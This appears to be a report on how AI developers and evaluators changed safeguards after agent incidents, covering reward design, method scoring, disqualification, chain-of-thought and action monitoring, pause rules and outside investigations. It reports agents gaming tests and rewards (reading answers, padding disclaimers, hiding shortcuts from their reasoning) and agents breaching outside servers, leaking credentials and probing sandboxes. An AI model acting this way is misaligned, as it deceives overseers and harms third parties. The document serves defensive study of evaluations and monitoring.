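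If correctly reporting a broken task earns only 0.3, reporting it immediately is worth about 0.11, and an honest attempt is the better choice. After many failures, the agent may raise its estimate that the task is broken to 90%. A report is then worth 0.27, compared with 0.02 for more honest work and 0.05 for a shortcut that succeeds 5% of the time. Incorrect reports must earn nothing, or agents would learn to report every hard task as broken.

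Agents also have to recognise when they need help. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by leaving out information that agents needed. They point out that most benchmarks reward only a correct result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks. Scale AI reports that frontier models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, the best results were 38% on database queries and 12% on software tasks.

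The harness can make this worse. In a follow-up, Scale AI found that Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions, sometimes because the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started building. Asking about a missing requirement is different from reporting an impossible task, but both require the agent to notice the problem and be allowed to interrupt its work.

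### Scoring how the agent got there

Evaluators can also make shortcuts less valuable by scoring the agent's method as well as its result. For coding tasks, CAISI suggests adding hidden tests that check different values. A program written to fit the visible tests would probably fail the hidden ones.

A scorer that reviews the method needs a clear rule about when seeing an answer counts as cheating. In one *BAITBENCH* task, agents often read the answers to the test set. The judges counted this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution used the answers. The ban on history-reading commands in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* is stricter and easier to apply, but some honest work fails under it.

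Models can game this kind of scoring too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model added many disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

Checking an agent's method can also backfire when the task is impossible. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents tried to fool a check that they wrongly expected. Method checks are safer if the agent can also report that the task is impossible.

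### Disqualifying runs afterwards

When agents rarely break the rules, CAISI suggests reviewing the transcripts after the test and discarding the runs with violations. If violations are common, it suggests adding a language model as a second scorer to check every run and automatically fail any with a violation.

Discarding runs that break a rule can produce a different score from counting them as failures. If a model passes 30 of 100 runs but breaks a rule in 10 of those 30, discarding the 10 leaves a pass rate of 20 out of 90, or 22%, while counting them as failures gives 20%. The difference can be much larger when the violations are mostly in the hardest tasks, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

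A second scorer applies the same standard to every run, but its mistakes change the results. If it wrongly fails 5% of honest passes, a model that should score 80% loses four percentage points, while one that should score 20% loses one. A person should therefore check a sample of its decisions, including runs it passes.

Disqualification is enough when an agent has only copied an answer, but if an agent is breaking into another company's servers, someone has to stop it during the run.

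### Monitoring runs as they happen

Before July, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored many of their internal coding agents but watched evaluations less closely. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' chains of thought, did not cover the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect agents aggressively probing their test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks its partners to monitor an agent's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout each run, using a monitor given the scope of the exercise. Anthropic has also added a version of the classifier to its riskier training environments, with changes meant to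 avoid rewarding models for evading it.

While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the runs inside its own sandbox software, it found no agent that had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that agents had used, but none led to outside systems being compromised.

#### OpenAI's test in hindsight

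OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors examine tool calls as well as reasoning, which matters because AISI found that models often take shortcuts without mentioning them in their reasoning and don't reliably report them afterwards.

OpenAI says its current system would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This result is retrospective, and OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the system may be less effective against attacks its developers haven't studied. A better test would use incidents that OpenAI set aside while improving the monitors, and would include the number of false alarms.

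OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions before they run. It can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Blocking an early action in a live run would have changed what followed, so these replays can't show whether the agents would have stopped or tried something else.

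### From alert to pause

Better detection might not have stopped the attack. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced a network-scanning alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue.

OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have favoured stopping the June run only if OpenAI had classified the scanning as severe.

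During the attack on July 11, a Hugging Face server disclosed its credentials at 04:38 UTC, and an agent had posted them to the message board by 05:04. Even a pause an hour after the disclosure would have come almost 12 hours before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, though too late to prevent the post. To stop that first leak, a monitor would have had to raise the alarm earlier or block the action automatically.

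In AISI's incident, detection took much longer than the response. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and the alert came on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

The table shows how far the main changes had progressed when the three organisations announced them in August, and what evidence they gave that the changes work.

| Change | Status in August | Evidence |
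|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifier that blocks escape attempts | Running on internal hacking evaluations | No detection rate reported |
| Anthropic: partner rules on scope, solvability and live monitoring | In force for outside hacking evaluations | Later replays support clear scope and a permitted way to stop |
| OpenAI: monitoring of reasoning and tool calls | Required for the models described above | Test in hindsight on the July attack |
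| OpenAI: 30-minute rule for pausing | Expected for the most severe alerts | None reported |
| OpenAI: automatic shutdown if staff don't respond | In development | None reported |
| AISI: live monitoring and solvability checks | Being introduced | None reported |

### Outside investigators

In late July, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents like these and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks these researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes.

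Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access at OpenAI. They did not have access to the main model or its training data, so they could learn much more about what the agents did than about why the model was inclined to do it.

Their investigation also doesn't confirm OpenAI's findings about its safeguards. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned fixes was outside their scope. OpenAI is still the only source for the harness result and the hindsight test.

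The investigators also depended on OpenAI to give them access. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a guaranteed right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents has somewhat broader terms than Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI. METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period, which could help it determine whether the incidents were isolated or part of a wider pattern, a question the OpenAI agreement did not cover.
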